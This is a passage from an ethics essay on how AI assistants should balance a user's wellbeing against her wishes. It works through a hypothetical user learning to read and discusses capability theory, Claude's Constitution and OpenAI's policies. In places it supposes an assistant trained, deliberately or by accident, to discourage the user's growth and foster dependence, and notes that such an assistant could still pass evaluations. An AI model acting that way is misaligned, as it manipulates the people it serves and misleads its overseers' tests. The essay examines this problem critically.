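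The items also need weights. Suppose a year of lessons would improve Ruth's education by 3 points and cost her 2 points of friendship, because it would take up the evenings she spends with Miriam. If the two goods count equally, she gains 1 point. If friendship counts double, she loses 1. Ruan thinks institutions should publish their weights, check whether a result holds for all the plausible ones, and accept that sometimes there will be no clear answer. Ruth's case has no clear answer, so the assistant would have no good reason to press lessons on her.

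Suppose every plausible weighting favours the lessons, and Ruth listens to the whole case and still says no. Ruan answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that satisfying preferences isn't neutral either, since it favours people's existing resources and adapted wants. On this view, the real choice is between value judgements that people can see and contest and ones that companies make in private. That is a good reply to a company that claims only to give people what they want, but it doesn't address Ruth's objection, because she isn't arguing about what assistants should aim at and would just like to be left alone. Even if she is mistaken about her own good, the assistant still needs a rule about how far it may go against her wishes.

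Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by saying that governments should protect capabilities and leave people free not to use them. The assistant can follow the same rule. This also makes the list easier to write, because it need only name opportunities, and guaranteeing a minimum of each requires less weighing of one against another than calculating a total. The assistant can then reasonably tell Ruth that the lessons are available but she doesn't have to take them.

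However, an assistant can't stand back the way a government can. A council can open a class and leave people to decide whether to come, but Ruth's assistant is with her every day. It has to either mention the lessons or not, and either read her a letter at once or suggest that she try the first line. Whatever it does will affect whether she uses the opportunity. If its target covered only opportunities, it would have done nothing wrong this year, because lessons were available throughout. A company could even train it to discourage people from taking lessons, and it would still meet that target.

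So the rule needs an addition when the agent protecting an opportunity can also influence the desire to use it. The company may leave the choice to Ruth only if it doesn't reward the assistant based on what she chooses. It can't score the assistant on how content she is to have given up, or on how often she asks it to read to her. Somebody must still list the interests to protect, since no company can watch over every interest a user might lose, and reading deserves more care than crosswords. But a mistake on this list does much less harm than a mistake on a list of things to promote, because someone who thinks an item doesn't belong there can ignore the offer.

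### What developers have published

The largest developers have begun to publish rules on these questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, combines several of the targets above. Under it, Claude should consider a user's immediate desires, deeper goals and right to make decisions about her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing. Claude shouldn't encourage people to use or rely on it more than is in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities.

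Ruth said exactly that on her first day, so this rule would have supported her lessons in the spring. The rule's requirements in December are less clear, because she might now endorse her reliance when she reflects on it, and the assistant helped bring that about.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, so that it doesn't impose one idea of the good life. On this view, honesty, encouraging real connection and supporting a person's growth are good, while flattery, manipulation, encouraging isolation, paternalism and moralising are bad. This is a short objective list, but it mostly covers ways of treating people, so it is closer to Zhi-Xuan's standards for a role than to Nussbaum's central capabilities.

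It also differs from Zhi-Xuan's proposal, because a developer wrote it with outside reviewers and the people affected didn't negotiate it. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object that its ethical terms are undefined and recommend anchoring them in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The list would then come from someone other than the developer. The Declaration includes a right to education, but that gives an assistant little guidance on how often to suggest learning the alphabet.

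OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). When it announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. This clearly rules out an assistant designed to put Ruth off reading. It is harder to apply to an assistant that puts her off reading because training happened to reward that behavior, since nobody gave that assistant an agenda.

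OpenAI has adopted something closer to an objective standard for dependence. It now treats emotional reliance on AI as a safety risk and trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. Clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, so a user who is happy to have no one but ChatGPT could still count as at risk. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that clarified the principles for how its models should relate to teenagers.

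These documents describe what the companies intend, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude doesn't always behave as they hope. Companies can check some of this behavior by testing replies, and Anthropic reports on its efforts to make its models flatter users less. But an assistant could pass such tests every day while Ruth lost interest in reading simply because it read her letters so well.
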